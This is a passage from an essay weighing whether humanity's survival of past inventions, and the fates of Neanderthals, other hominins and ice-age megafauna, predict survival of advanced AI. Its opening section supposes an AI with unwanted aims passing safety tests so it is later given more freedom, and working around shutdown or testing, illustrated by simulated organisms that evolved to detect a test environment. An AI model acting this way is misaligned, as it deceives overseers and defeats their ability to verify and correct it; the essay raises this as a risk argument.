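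*People can study a tool's failures and repair it.* According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes this point by citing the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. Pinker thinks safety is likewise part of building AI.

This describes bridge building today. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely, and that engineers reached today's standards after many crashes. They also understood the physics and designed each part accordingly. AI developers choose a system's general structure and training process, but they don't design most of what results, and they have to experiment to find out what it can do. The paper acknowledges that nobody has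 established how much past safety came from understanding and how much from trial and error. Unless researchers understand AI systems well enough to predict them, mistakes must remain small enough to learn from. People couldn't learn by trial and error how to store a virus that would kill nearly everyone if it escaped.

*Finally, tools don't work around countermeasures.* An inspector may miss cracks in a dam, but the dam doesn't hide them. An AI with aims its developers would reject might behave well in tests so that it is later allowed to act more freely. AI would share this protection only if passing a test were good evidence that a system is safe outside it.

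Something can defeat a test without having aims. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating while they were in it. Ofria then varied the test to make it harder to recognize, but the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Selection favored whichever organisms passed the test, and training an AI system could have the same effect.

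Some of the other protections depend on this last one. People can't rely on switching a system off, or on testing it after a failure, if the system can work around those countermeasures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology, have to show that such protections will continue to work.

### Inventions that spread on their own

Nearly all of the hundred inventions had most of these protections, so we can't tell from the inventions alone which protections mattered. We can learn more by looking at things that people released and then stopped directing.

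In 1974 people brought the predatory rosy wolf snail to Tahiti to control the giant African snail, a farm pest. Three years later someone released the wolf snail on the neighboring island of Moorea.

Nobody monitored either release of the predatory wolf snail, and by 1982 it had spread widely on Moorea. The native tree snails had no known natural predators. A wolf snail eats about 45 to 52 snails of their size per year, while a tree snail has between 4 and 41 young, depending on the species. *Extinction accounts* (Gerlach, 2026) reports that within a decade, at least 75% of the tree snail species of the Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, had disappeared from the wild.

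People had been killing the same snails for about a century. They made necklaces from around 250 shells each and crowns from around 500, and the biologist Henry Crampton collected 400,000 for research. Gerlach thinks the shell trade may have reduced the snails' numbers on the island of Huahine, but on Tahiti and Moorea they remained abundant until the wolf snail came. Collectors worked in a few places, the necklace makers took only adults, and everyone stopped when they had enough. The wolf snail ate young and old, bred quickly, and spread across whole islands. The comparison is imperfect, since the wolf snail probably also killed far more snails than the collectors did, but it could kill that many because it multiplied and hunted without anyone's help.

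Most such releases have much smaller effects. *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs* reports that people released seventeen species of predatory snail in Hawaii and that at least three became established. Even in the Society Islands, the predators later declined, a few tree snail populations survived, and conservationists have kept other species alive in captivity.

Humanity has survived biological pest control, as it has other inventions, but the wolf snails released for this purpose preyed on tree snails, not humans. To the tree snails, the wolf snail was a newly arrived species, and neither they nor the people who released it could stop it. The wolf snail is a borderline case of a tool because it needed no user after its release.

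Software can spread on its own too. In November 1988 a program began copying itself from computer to computer across the Internet, which then mainly connected research centers. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Computer Security* (1989) that the program infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centers. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. People lost working time, but the program did no permanent damage.

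This program, a type known as a worm, spread between computers without depending on a user. *The internet worm* describes how analysts used its code to work out how it broke in, and the program had no way to change its methods in response. The worm therefore extends the tool record a little, by showing that people can deal with an invention that spreads on its own, at least when they can learn about it faster than it adapts. They were also lucky in what it did once it got in, since GAO found that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

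### Is "technology" too broad a class?

A critic could say that these protections are too different to count as a common cause of survival. If people survived the alphabet because letters can't injure anyone, and hydrogen bombs because governments have been afraid to use them, then the record is a hundred separate records with one case in each, none of them about AI.

Defenders of the induction can reply, as with the hundred waxes, that the variety of past technologies strengthens the evidence, because it suggests that something general has protected us. A good candidate is that tools do nothing without users, which is true of both alphabets and hydrogen bombs.

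The reply succeeds against some reasons for thinking AI is different. People have survived inventions made of all sorts of materials, for all sorts of purposes, including several that changed how they think and communicate, so it isn't enough to say that AI is strange or will transform society. But hardly any of those inventions acted without a user, and only a few, such as nuclear weapons, could have killed a large part of humanity. These two properties matter most here, and the record hardly tests whether people could survive an invention with both.

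## Other human species and the spread of Homo sapiens

The record of newly arrived intelligent species seems more relevant than that of past tools to an invention that could act on its own, because the newcomers acted for themselves and some of the incumbents died out. The closest cases to AI may be those where one human species spread into land where another lived, since both could plan, cooperate and make tools. Alexander's dozen successions also come from the human family, but he named only the first two, so checking his count requires working out which species lived when and what happened to them.

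### Which species were still alive

*Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa. According to Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, the expansion that gave rise to all present-day people outside Africa took place around 60,000 to 70,000 years ago. Up to five other human species might still have been alive in Europe and Asia:

- *Neanderthals* lived in Europe and western Asia. Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues (2020), in *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change*, put their end in Europe at 41,000 to 39,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *Homo sapiens* arrived there. Some archaeologists have argued that Neanderthals held out in Gibraltar until 24,000 years ago, but this date is so controversial that Raia and colleagues left it out.
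- *Denisovans* lived in Asia. They left DNA in the sediment of Denisova Cave in Siberia after 80,000 years ago, according to *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave*. A rib from the Tibetan Plateau, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences mentions in its account of Denisovan fossils, is between 48,000 and 32,000 years old.
- *Homo floresiensis* was a very small species on the Indonesian island of Flores. The published dates that van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, used have it surviving until about 20,000 years ago. Later work at the cave where it lived suggests that it was gone by about 50,000 years ago, so it may or may not have met *Homo sapiens*.
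- *Homo luzonensis* left a few bones and teeth in a cave in the Philippines, at least 50,000 years old. Nobody knows when it died out.
- *Homo erectus* survived longest on Java. Older estimates had it living there until about 30,000 years ago, but Raia and colleagues accept a newer date of 117,000 to 107,000. *Homo sapiens* reached the region about 50,000 years after that.

Living people carry some Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA, so *Homo sapiens* certainly met both. Nobody has shown that it met the other three.

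Even a skeleton can mislead people about such meetings. In the 1950s an archaeologist dug up a child at Starosele in Crimea, and some researchers thought it was transitional between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. As *A new late Neanderthal from Crimea reveals long-distance connections across Eurasia* recounts, excavations in the 1990s showed that the child most likely came from a much later burial, perhaps a late medieval one. (Researchers have now identified a bone fragment from the same site that really is Neanderthal.)

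The biggest recent advance concerns the Denisovans, whom scientists first identified in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone and until recently could study only from fragments. In *The proteome of the late Middle Pleistocene Harbin individual*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2025) examined a nearly complete skull from Harbin in China, at least 146,000 years old, which other researchers had assigned to a new species called *Homo longi*. They recovered 95 proteins, including three Denisovan variants. They also extracted mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, from hardened plaque on the teeth. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reports that this evidence links the skull to early Denisovans from Siberia. In *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*, Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025) predicted Denisovan anatomy from the way Denisovan genes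 were regulated and compared it with disputed skulls. Harbin was one of the three closest matches.

A near-complete Denisovan skull held a brain as large as those of Neanderthals and people today, according to Scientific American's *First Near-Complete Denisovan Skull Reveals What This Ancient Human Cousin Looked Like*. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that *Homo sapiens* was much cleverer than the other human species it met as it spread.

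### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Only the Neanderthals left enough remains for researchers to test explanations for their disappearance in any detail, and those explanations disagree on whether *Homo sapiens* had an advantage at all.

The climate scientist Axel Timmermann concluded that competition from *Homo sapiens* drove the Neanderthals to extinction. For *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), he built a computer model in which the two species move across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation change. They compete for the same food and sometimes interbreed. According to the IBS Center for Climate Physics, which he directs, he could switch competition, interbreeding and abrupt climate change on or off and compare the results with fossil and genetic evidence. The simulated extinction was realistic only if *Homo sapiens* was considerably better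 at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but weren't a major cause overall. Timmermann adds that Neanderthals had already lived through more dramatic ones.

This result is the strongest support for the newcomer induction. But Timmermann put the advantage into the model himself, as a number that could represent better hunting, resistance to disease or a higher birth rate. People who fear AI as a newcomer usually have something like better hunting in mind. A species that spread because its members had more children would be a less relevant precedent.

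Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether *Homo sapiens* needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. Their model gives neither species an advantage. It has two regions, Africa and Europe (including the Levant, the land along the eastern Mediterranean), each with room for a fixed number of hunter-gatherer bands. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band in the region, chosen at random regardless of species, takes its place. Occasionally, a band from Africa is also a candidate to fill a gap in Europe.

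The Neanderthals still always die out in the end. If the *Homo sapiens* bands in Europe all disappear, more can come from Africa, but if the Neanderthal bands all disappear, there are none elsewhere to replace them. Suppose there is room for 100 bands in Europe. Once a band from Africa has settled there, its descendants have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over the whole region, the same as any other band's. Nearly every arrival fails. But if 500 bands settle, and we treat them as independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is only

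0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007.

Kolodny and Feldman also model Neanderthal migration into Africa. If bands in both regions were equally likely to migrate, the odds that *Homo sapiens* would take over both regions were a little below the square of the ratio of the African population to the European one. With three times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, the odds would be slightly less than 9 to 1. They note that a small advantage for either species would have made little difference, because chance matters more than selection when populations are small.

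They then checked whether the process would finish within the 12,000 years they assumed the two species had coexisted. For a European population of 5,000 people in bands of 50, it would take too long only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years.

This shows that we can't infer from the Neanderthals' disappearance alone that *Homo sapiens* had an advantage. As Kolodny and Feldman say, it doesn't show that there was none. If the model is right, the Neanderthals don't belong in the newcomer class, because *Homo sapiens* was no more capable than they were. They would still be a worrying precedent, because they would have lost to newcomers who were no more capable but kept arriving from a larger population.

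Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, left *Homo sapiens* out of their simulations to see whether Neanderthals could have died out simply because there were so few of them. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 over 10,000 years, with births and deaths based largely on recent hunter-gatherers. They considered inbreeding, random fluctuations in births, deaths and the sex ratio, and *Allee effects*, the difficulties that come with low numbers, such as finding a mate or enough people for a hunt.

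Inbreeding alone was rarely enough to cause extinction. If populations carried as many harmful mutations as people do today, only those that started with 50 members were at risk. Neanderthals may have been worse off than this assumes. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate that inbreeding made them at least 40% less fit than *Homo sapiens*, and *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* presents skeletal evidence that inbreeding played a role in their extinction.

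Allee effects were more dangerous. In the simulations, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

0.33 × N / (N + A),

where N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the effect. Without it, a third of women give birth each year, so each has a child about every three years. In a population that began with 1,000 members, all ten simulations ended in extinction once A reached 301. The share at the start is then 0.33 × 1000 / 1301 ≈ 0.25, or a child every four years, which is well within the range for recent hunter-gatherers. As the population shrinks, the share falls further. *Living on the edge* finds a similar sensitivity to infant deaths. If survival among the youngest children fell by just under 1.5%, the Neanderthals would have died out in less than 2,000 years.

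If Neanderthals were so vulnerable, it is odd that they lasted so long. Genetic studies suggest that their population was already small about 400,000 years ago and stayed small almost until the end. Suppose the risk of extinction was only one in ten every 10,000 years. The chance of surviving 36 such periods in a row would have been

0.9³⁶ ≈ 0.02.

Vaesen and colleagues reply that a population spread over many groups can last a long time before all of them are unlucky at once. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence if this happened just after *Homo sapiens* arrived. More plausibly, the newcomers made an existing weakness worse. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that *Homo sapiens* may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another. In that case, the newcomers would have contributed to the extinction even if they were no cleverer than Neanderthals and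 ate different food.

Raia and colleagues looked at climate instead. They estimated the temperatures, rainfall and plant growth where each of six human species lived, and compared the climates it occupied in each period with all those it occupied during its existence. For *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* (an earlier species and a possible ancestor of both Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*) and the Neanderthals, this range narrowed sharply just before the species died out. A smaller territory didn't explain the narrowing in Neanderthals or *Homo heidelbergensis*, though it might in a species already dying out for another reason. All three species were also more vulnerable to climate change than *Homo sapiens*. This was true of Neanderthals even when judged only by the climates they had lived in before *Homo sapiens* reached Europe.

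They concluded that climate was the main cause of these extinctions, though competition probably added to the Neanderthals' risk. In their own results, the case for climate is weakest for the Neanderthals, the only species in the study known to have overlapped with *Homo sapiens* just before it died out. Unlike *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, the Neanderthals did not last live in climates that were very unusual for their species, and they were the least vulnerable of the three.

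Each of these studies shows that a particular cause could have been enough under certain assumptions, and several of the causes could have worked together. The timing makes it likely that *Homo sapiens* contributed to the extinction, but it is much harder to show that intelligence did. Population densities rose two- to tenfold in many parts of Europe around the time of the replacement and in the ten thousand years after it, and art and complex tools became much more common. But Kolodny and Feldman point out that the two species' tools in the Levant had been indistinguishable before then. They suggest that the cultural changes in Europe may have resulted from contact between the species rather than caused the Neanderthals' disappearance.

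There is also little evidence that *Homo sapiens* killed off the Neanderthals directly. *Living on the edge* argues that Neanderthals lived too far apart for violence to explain more than local losses, and that diseases caught from *Homo sapiens* would have wiped them out faster than the archaeological record suggests.

### Interbreeding

A child with one Neanderthal and one *Homo sapiens* parent gets about half of its DNA from each. If its descendants keep having children with *Homo sapiens*, the Neanderthal share roughly halves each generation. Raia and colleagues cite an estimate that other human species contributed probably less than 2% of the DNA of people today. The figure varies by region. Neanderthal DNA makes up about 1 to 2% of the genome in people outside Africa, while Denisovan DNA reaches a few percent in Papua New Guinea and nearby islands and is rare in most other places.

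Raia and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the species seldom interbred. But it could also result from a small population merging completely into a large one. If there was one Neanderthal for every 50 *Homo sapiens*, and individuals of both species left the same number of descendants on average, the combined population would have 1/51, or about 2%, Neanderthal DNA. Amadei and colleagues estimate that the Neanderthal population was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than that of *Homo sapiens*, a range that includes this ratio.

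Amadei and colleagues propose that merging might explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. In their model, small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children there, and neither species has an advantage. For example, if newcomers make up 5% of a community after each arrival, the remaining Neanderthal share after 50 arrivals is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The researchers calculate that Neanderthals could have lost almost all their distinct genetic identity in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

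Absorption through interbreeding may have been too slow to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. Kolodny and Feldman put their coexistence with Homo sapiens in the Levant and Europe at 10,000 to 15,000 years, and in western Europe it lasted only a few thousand. Timmermann included interbreeding in his model and did not find it to be the cause. Amadei and colleagues accept that other factors may have contributed, so absorption probably explains only part of the disappearance.

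Even if the Neanderthals were partly absorbed into Homo sapiens, they did not survive in the strict sense, because there are none left. Their communities also disappeared, which is a loss for anyone who cares about a group's control over its own future. But absorption is very different from being killed or starved out, because the Neanderthals could have disappeared this way even if every one of them had lived a full life and had children and grandchildren.

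The Neanderthal case is harder to apply to AI because people and AI systems can't have children together. To the extent that interbreeding explains why the Neanderthals disappeared, the explanation doesn't carry over. People replaced by AI would also lack the consolation of having descendants among their replacements.

### Arrivals that failed

*Homo sapiens* had left Africa before. Kolodny and Feldman mention remains in the Levant from as early as 120,000 years ago, and Amadei and colleagues think the species may have arrived more than 200,000 years ago. Neanderthal genomes contain traces of interbreeding with *Homo sapiens* from 200,000 to 250,000 years ago. These early groups died out, while the Neanderthals survived for tens of thousands of years more.

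The incumbents thus survived meetings with the same species that later replaced them. The early arrivals may not yet have been more capable than the incumbents, and the later ones may have had better tools or fuller language. That would fit the rule that the more capable newcomer always wins, but it needs evidence other than the fact that the later arrivals won. Otherwise we would be calling whoever wins more capable, and no case could count against the rule.

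Small groups often die out by bad luck. Suppose we change Kolodny and Feldman's model so that bands of *Homo sapiens* are 5% more likely than Neanderthal bands to take over an empty territory. If a single band settles in a region with many territories, its line would still die out about 95% of the time. The failure of a few small groups is therefore weak evidence that they had no advantage.

If *Homo sapiens* had become common and then declined, that would be stronger evidence that it lacked a strong advantage. Kolodny and Feldman explain that a species with a strong advantage should almost never decline once it is common, whereas one without an advantage sometimes will. They think the early *Homo sapiens* groups may have been fairly numerous, because interbreeding is most likely to leave detectable traces when both species are common in the same region. But the remains are sparse, and archaeologists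 may have mistaken some early *Homo sapiens* sites for Neanderthal ones.

Failed arrivals show that newcomers don't always win, but they shouldn't have reassured the incumbents. An observer in the Levant 100,000 years ago could have argued that Neanderthals had always survived *Homo sapiens* and so probably always would. That prediction would have been right until the last arrival. The argument that humans will probably survive AI because they have survived every past technology uses the same reasoning.

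### Checking the dozen successions

According to Alexander's sentence in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, in each of his dozen cases a species created a more intelligent successor, and the successor then wiped it out. It is hard to find a case in which both claims are clearly true.

Some species end by evolving into another, which we can call *extinction by descent*. Spoken Latin in Italy became Italian in a similar way, as children spoke a little differently from their parents over many generations. Raia and colleagues think *Homo habilis* probably ended like this, as did *Homo ergaster*, an African form that some researchers class with *Homo erectus*. If *Homo habilis* became a later species, its successor did not wipe it out.

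The other possibility is that a species dies out while its competitors live on. The newcomer induction requires this, and requires that the two species lived in the same region at the same time. Van Holstein and Foley's table lists 16 extinct hominins (species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees), but it is hard to find a dozen species that a more capable contemporary replaced.

These two kinds of ending can overlap, because part of a species may evolve into a new one while the rest stays much the same. Alexander's second example, *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*, may be such a case. The two coexisted for about 160,000 years according to the published dates in van Holstein and Foley's table, or roughly a million years according to models that allow for missing fossils. Van Holstein and Foley suggest that *Homo erectus* may have outcompeted early forms of *Homo* because of changes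 in its diet and life history. If they are right, this is the closest match to Alexander's description, although the replacement was extremely slow.

Van Holstein and Foley's argument starts from their finding that extinctions in *Homo* were more common when there were fewer hominin species. If similar species were competing, we would expect more extinctions when there were more species. This pattern could arise if one innovative species replaced several others at about the same time, as they think *Homo sapiens* may also have done. A change in climate that killed several species together could also explain it, and they say they can't rule that out.

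The dates are also a problem. In the models that allow for missing fossils, the probability that the pattern is real is above 99%, but those models place the Neanderthals' extinction about 10,000 years ago, some 30,000 years after their last accepted fossils. The probability falls to 77% with the published dates, which still have *Homo erectus* alive 30,000 years ago, far later than Raia and colleagues accept. Some of the extinctions that look simultaneous may therefore have been tens of thousands of years apart.

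Early *Homo* doesn't seem to have eliminated its other relatives quickly either. *Paranthropus*, a group of hominins outside our genus, was still alive about a million years ago, more than a million years after *Homo habilis* appeared. Van Holstein and Foley report that competition in East Africa probably made the two groups' premolars more different. In animals, such changes often mean that competitors have come to rely on different foods, which helps them coexist.

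Raia and colleagues argue that *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis* both died out with no other human species to compete with them. The argument is good for *Homo erectus* on Java, if the newer date is right. It is weaker for *Homo heidelbergensis*. Raia and colleagues assigned a skull from Dali in China to that species, but Mishol and colleagues now list it among the skulls closest to Denisovans. They also list Kabwe 1, a skull from Zambia that many researchers have assigned to *Homo heidelbergensis*. If some of the supposed last members of the species were Denisovans, or close to them, we no longer know when the species died out or whether it had competitors.

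Of the species that disappeared around the time *Homo sapiens* spread, the Neanderthals are the one clear case of replacement, because *Homo sapiens* took over their whole range soon after arriving. The Denisovans are a probable case, but the date of their disappearance is too uncertain to show how quickly they were replaced. *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis* are only possible cases, because they may have been gone before *Homo sapiens* came. Adding *Homo habilis* gives at most five cases, and no one has shown that greater intelligence was decisive in any of them. Zach Freitas-Groff, who has estimated the risk from AI using the record of species, left out human species because he found their record too unclear.

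Four of the five cases also belong to a single expansion of *Homo sapiens*, which coincided with the loss of many large animals. So the cases are not independent, and they are better evidence about that species than about newcomers in general.

Alexander's point about rival counts doesn't depend on the figure being right. But some people do argue from the figure, and for them it matters that the two halves of his description don't fit the same species. Neanderthals didn't create *Homo sapiens*, which came from Africa. *Homo habilis* may have given rise to its own successor, but probably by evolving into it. AI differs from both cases because people are building it and won't evolve into it.

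## Other animals and the arrival of humans

As *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, it met at most a few other human species but hundreds of species of large animals. It reached their habitats at times ranging from about 50,000 years ago in Australia to within the last thousand years in New Zealand. Researchers can therefore compare many arrivals, although the newcomer was the same species each time.

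### What disappeared, and when

Biologists often use the word *megafauna* for animals heavier than about 44 kg. According to Barnosky (2008), in *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions*, half of the mammal species of this size, and two-thirds of the genera, disappeared between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. (A genus is a group of closely related species.) Barnosky found large differences between continents:

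| Continent | Genera lost | Main losses (years ago) | Human species there before *Homo sapiens*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 of 16 (88%) | 50,000–40,000 | No |
| South America | 50 of 60 (83%) | 12,000–8,000 | No |
| North America | 34 of 47 (72%) | 13,500–11,500 | No |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 (35%) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 | Yes |
| Africa | 10 of 48 (21%) | Few reliable dates | Yes |

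These counts include genera that died out on one continent but survived on another, as horses did when they vanished from the Americas.

A later count gives much the same ranking. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) included mammals down to 10 kg and found 177 species that disappeared from at least one continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. South America lost 62, North America 43, Asia 38, Australasia 26, Europe 19 and Africa 18. These numbers add up to 206, presumably because some species disappeared from more than one continent. Uruguay lost 78% of its large mammal species, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13%.

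The largest animals were the most likely to die out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a ton or more. Only 11 are left: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. On the continents, very few mammal species under 10 kg disappeared. *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction* (Lister, 2011) points out that the losses were far smaller than in the great mass extinctions, such as the one 66 million years ago that killed about 75% of all species. So most of the animal species that people met are still here, and the high percentages apply only to large animals.

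### People or climate

Many of these animals died out during or just after the last ice age, when the climate was changing quickly. Scientists have argued for two centuries about whether the climate or people caused the extinctions, and they can tell the two causes apart in several ways.

Australia lost its megafauna tens of thousands of years before the Americas did, and people also reached it much earlier. Svenning and colleagues report that wherever *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, the well-dated extinctions all happened around that time or later. Some of the best dates for the extinctions come from the spores of fungi that grow on dung, because fewer spores end up in lake mud when large plant-eaters become rare. At one site in northeastern Australia, the spores declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. Two other studies of the continent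 state their conclusions in their titles: *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues, 2016) and *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction* (van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues, 2017).

Earlier ice ages provide another test. For about a million years, long ice ages have alternated with shorter warm periods in cycles of roughly 100,000 years. Svenning and colleagues note that several earlier ice ages were colder than the last one and had equally abrupt swings in temperature, but large animals survived them. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and disappeared from both only around the end of the last ice age.

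Islands that people settled late provide a third test. Large or medium-sized animals died out on Sardinia about 7,500 years ago, in the Antilles about 4,000, on New Caledonia about 3,000, on Madagascar about 1,000 and in New Zealand about 600. The climate has been fairly stable throughout this period, and no single change in it could explain losses on such different dates, though it may have contributed in some places. According to *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025), the decline began with a drying climate in the driest part of the island and with the arrival of farmers and herders in the wetter parts. The spread of farming and herding then wiped out the large animals across the island.

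The fourth clue is size. Earlier changes in climate killed off many trees and mollusks but did not single out large animals. Hunters do, because a large animal provides more meat, and because large animals breed slowly. Suppose 100,000 mammoths could increase by at most 4% a year, and hunters killed 5% of them each year. The herd would shrink by only 1% a year, but after 700 years there would be

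100,000 × 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 88

mammoths left. A species that could increase by 50% a year would easily survive the same hunting.

Sandom and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. They divided the world into the part of Africa where humans evolved, the regions where earlier human species had lived, and the regions where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species. This division alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses between countries, while their best measures of climate change accounted for 20%. The 229 countries are not independent cases, because neighboring countries shared most of their animals and were often settled by the same wave of people. But the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for similarities between neighbors.

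They did find a link with temperature in Eurasia, where losses were heavier in places that had warmed more since the ice age. They suspect that the cold had kept earlier human species out of the far north, so that animals there had been safe until *Homo sapiens* came. Other researchers give climate a larger role. According to *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people*, models that combine climate with human arrival fit the extinctions on five landmasses best. In the studies that Svenning and colleagues review, climate makes a small or negligible difference, and *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) also attributes an overriding impact to *Homo sapiens*. (Svenning was an author of Sandom's study too, so these conclusions are less independent than they look.)

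The global evidence that people were the main cause of the megafauna extinctions is strong, but how they caused them is less clear. Nobody has found a site in Australia where people killed megafauna, and people in South America hunted some of these animals for about 10,000 years, so the old account of hunters wiping out a continent's megafauna within centuries is wrong.

### The best case for climate

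North America is the hardest place to separate the effects of human arrival from those of climate change. People were spreading across the continent around the time of the Younger Dryas, a cold period from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, and most of its large mammals disappeared around then. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) is the strongest recent argument for climate as the cause.

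Stewart and colleagues used radiocarbon dates from animal remains and archaeological sites as a rough measure of how many animals and people were alive at different times. Because a radiocarbon date can be off by centuries, they analyzed many possible sequences of events that fit the dates. If a growing population of hunters had caused the extinctions, the number of animals should have fallen as the number of people rose. They found no such relationship in the period from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago. Instead, the number of animals fell when temperatures recorded in Greenland ice fell.

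They also explained why the Younger Dryas might have been worse for large animals than earlier cold periods. More extreme seasons gave plants less time to grow, rising carbon dioxide may have made them less nutritious, and in some regions the vegetation changed within a century. Moose and deer could cope with this better than mammoths and ground sloths. The earlier *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) was less one-sided. It linked three cases of extinction to hunting and found five others consistent with climate change. Stewart and colleagues used its data but thought its statistical method was unreliable.

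Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022) replied in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka* that the data couldn't support either conclusion. They estimated that about a quarter of the "human" dates did not come from human activity. The clearest evidence of people hunting the extinct species belongs to the Clovis culture and covers at most 700 of the 3,300 years in the analysis. Bones also decay over time, so fewer survive from earlier, colder times, and that alone could make animals seem to have been scarcer in the cold.

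Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) removed the disputed dates, reran the analysis and got the same result. They also pointed out that the shorter period they now used, from 14,200 to 11,700 years ago, was warmer near its start, so decay should have produced the opposite of the pattern they found. But they agreed that the data have serious limitations and that larger datasets could change the result.

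Their result counts against the version of the human explanation in which a growing number of hunters killed a growing number of animals. It is weaker evidence against a low, steady rate of killing, which destroyed the herd in the mammoth example without any growth in the number of hunters. The Younger Dryas also can't explain the losses in Australia or New Zealand. If climate did cause most of the North American losses, the newcomer record would lose one of its largest cases, but the differences between the other continents would still need an explanation.

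### Why Africa lost less

Africa is the most useful case for the induction, because most of its large animals survived alongside people. If we knew what protected them, we could ask whether humans would have the same protection against AI.

People mostly wanted these animals for food. AI doesn't eat, so competition for land and energy would be a closer parallel, and Barnosky tested something like it. He estimated the combined weight of all people and all large wild mammals at different times. Until about 15,000 years ago, the weight of people grew by roughly as much as the weight of the animals fell, as if people had taken over their share of the food supply. After that, the weight of the animals fell much faster than the weight of people rose. Barnosky concluded that competition wasn't enough and that hunting, habitat changes and climate must have contributed. Competition, the explanation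 that applies most easily to AI, therefore doesn't account for the worst of the losses.

The most common explanation for why more large animals survived in Africa is that human ancestors became hunters there gradually, over perhaps two million years or more, so the animals had time to adapt. Svenning and colleagues admit that it is unclear how the animals adapted, though animals that people hunt heavily today tend to become smaller and breed more. People have lived with AI for only a few decades, but they adapt by learning, which is far faster than evolving. African hunters improved slowly enough for evolution to keep up with them. People would have similar protection if they learned to manage each generation of AI before a much more capable one arrived. If AI became far more capable in one step, people would be closer to the position of the Australian megafauna.

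Svenning and colleagues also discuss a less comforting explanation, that the vulnerable species had already died out. Africa had been losing very large plant-eaters and sabertooth cats for more than a million years, and earlier human species may have been partly responsible. The largest tortoises disappeared first in Africa, then on the mainland of Eurasia, then in Australia and the Americas, and finally on many islands, which is roughly the order in which humans reached these places. If this explanation is right, living with humans for a long time only removed the species that couldn't cope and did not make the others safer. This offers humans no protection, because they are a single species and would have to survive the first encounter.

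Many animals outside Africa and southern Eurasia also had no experience of humans. A ground sloth had no reason to run from a small animal walking on two legs. People facing AI have one advantage over these animals, which is that they can warn each other about a danger none of them has experienced, but a warning helps only if people believe it and can act on it.

*Slow breeding* made large animals vulnerable everywhere. Barnosky counts humans as megafauna because we weigh about 67 kg on average, and we usually have one child at a time. But slow-breeding species died out because their deaths exceeded their births year after year and they could do nothing about it. Billions of people would notice a steady rise in deaths and look for the cause. Slow breeding would matter more if a disaster had already killed most people.

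Large animals may also have survived in Africa because parasites and diseases that had evolved along with humans kept human numbers down. The counterpart for AI would be a limit on its growth, such as its need for chips and electricity that people supply. Barnosky also cites evidence that the large animals that survived tended to live far from people. If humans used AI in every part of their economy, they would probably have nowhere to keep out of its way.

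### Fates short of extinction

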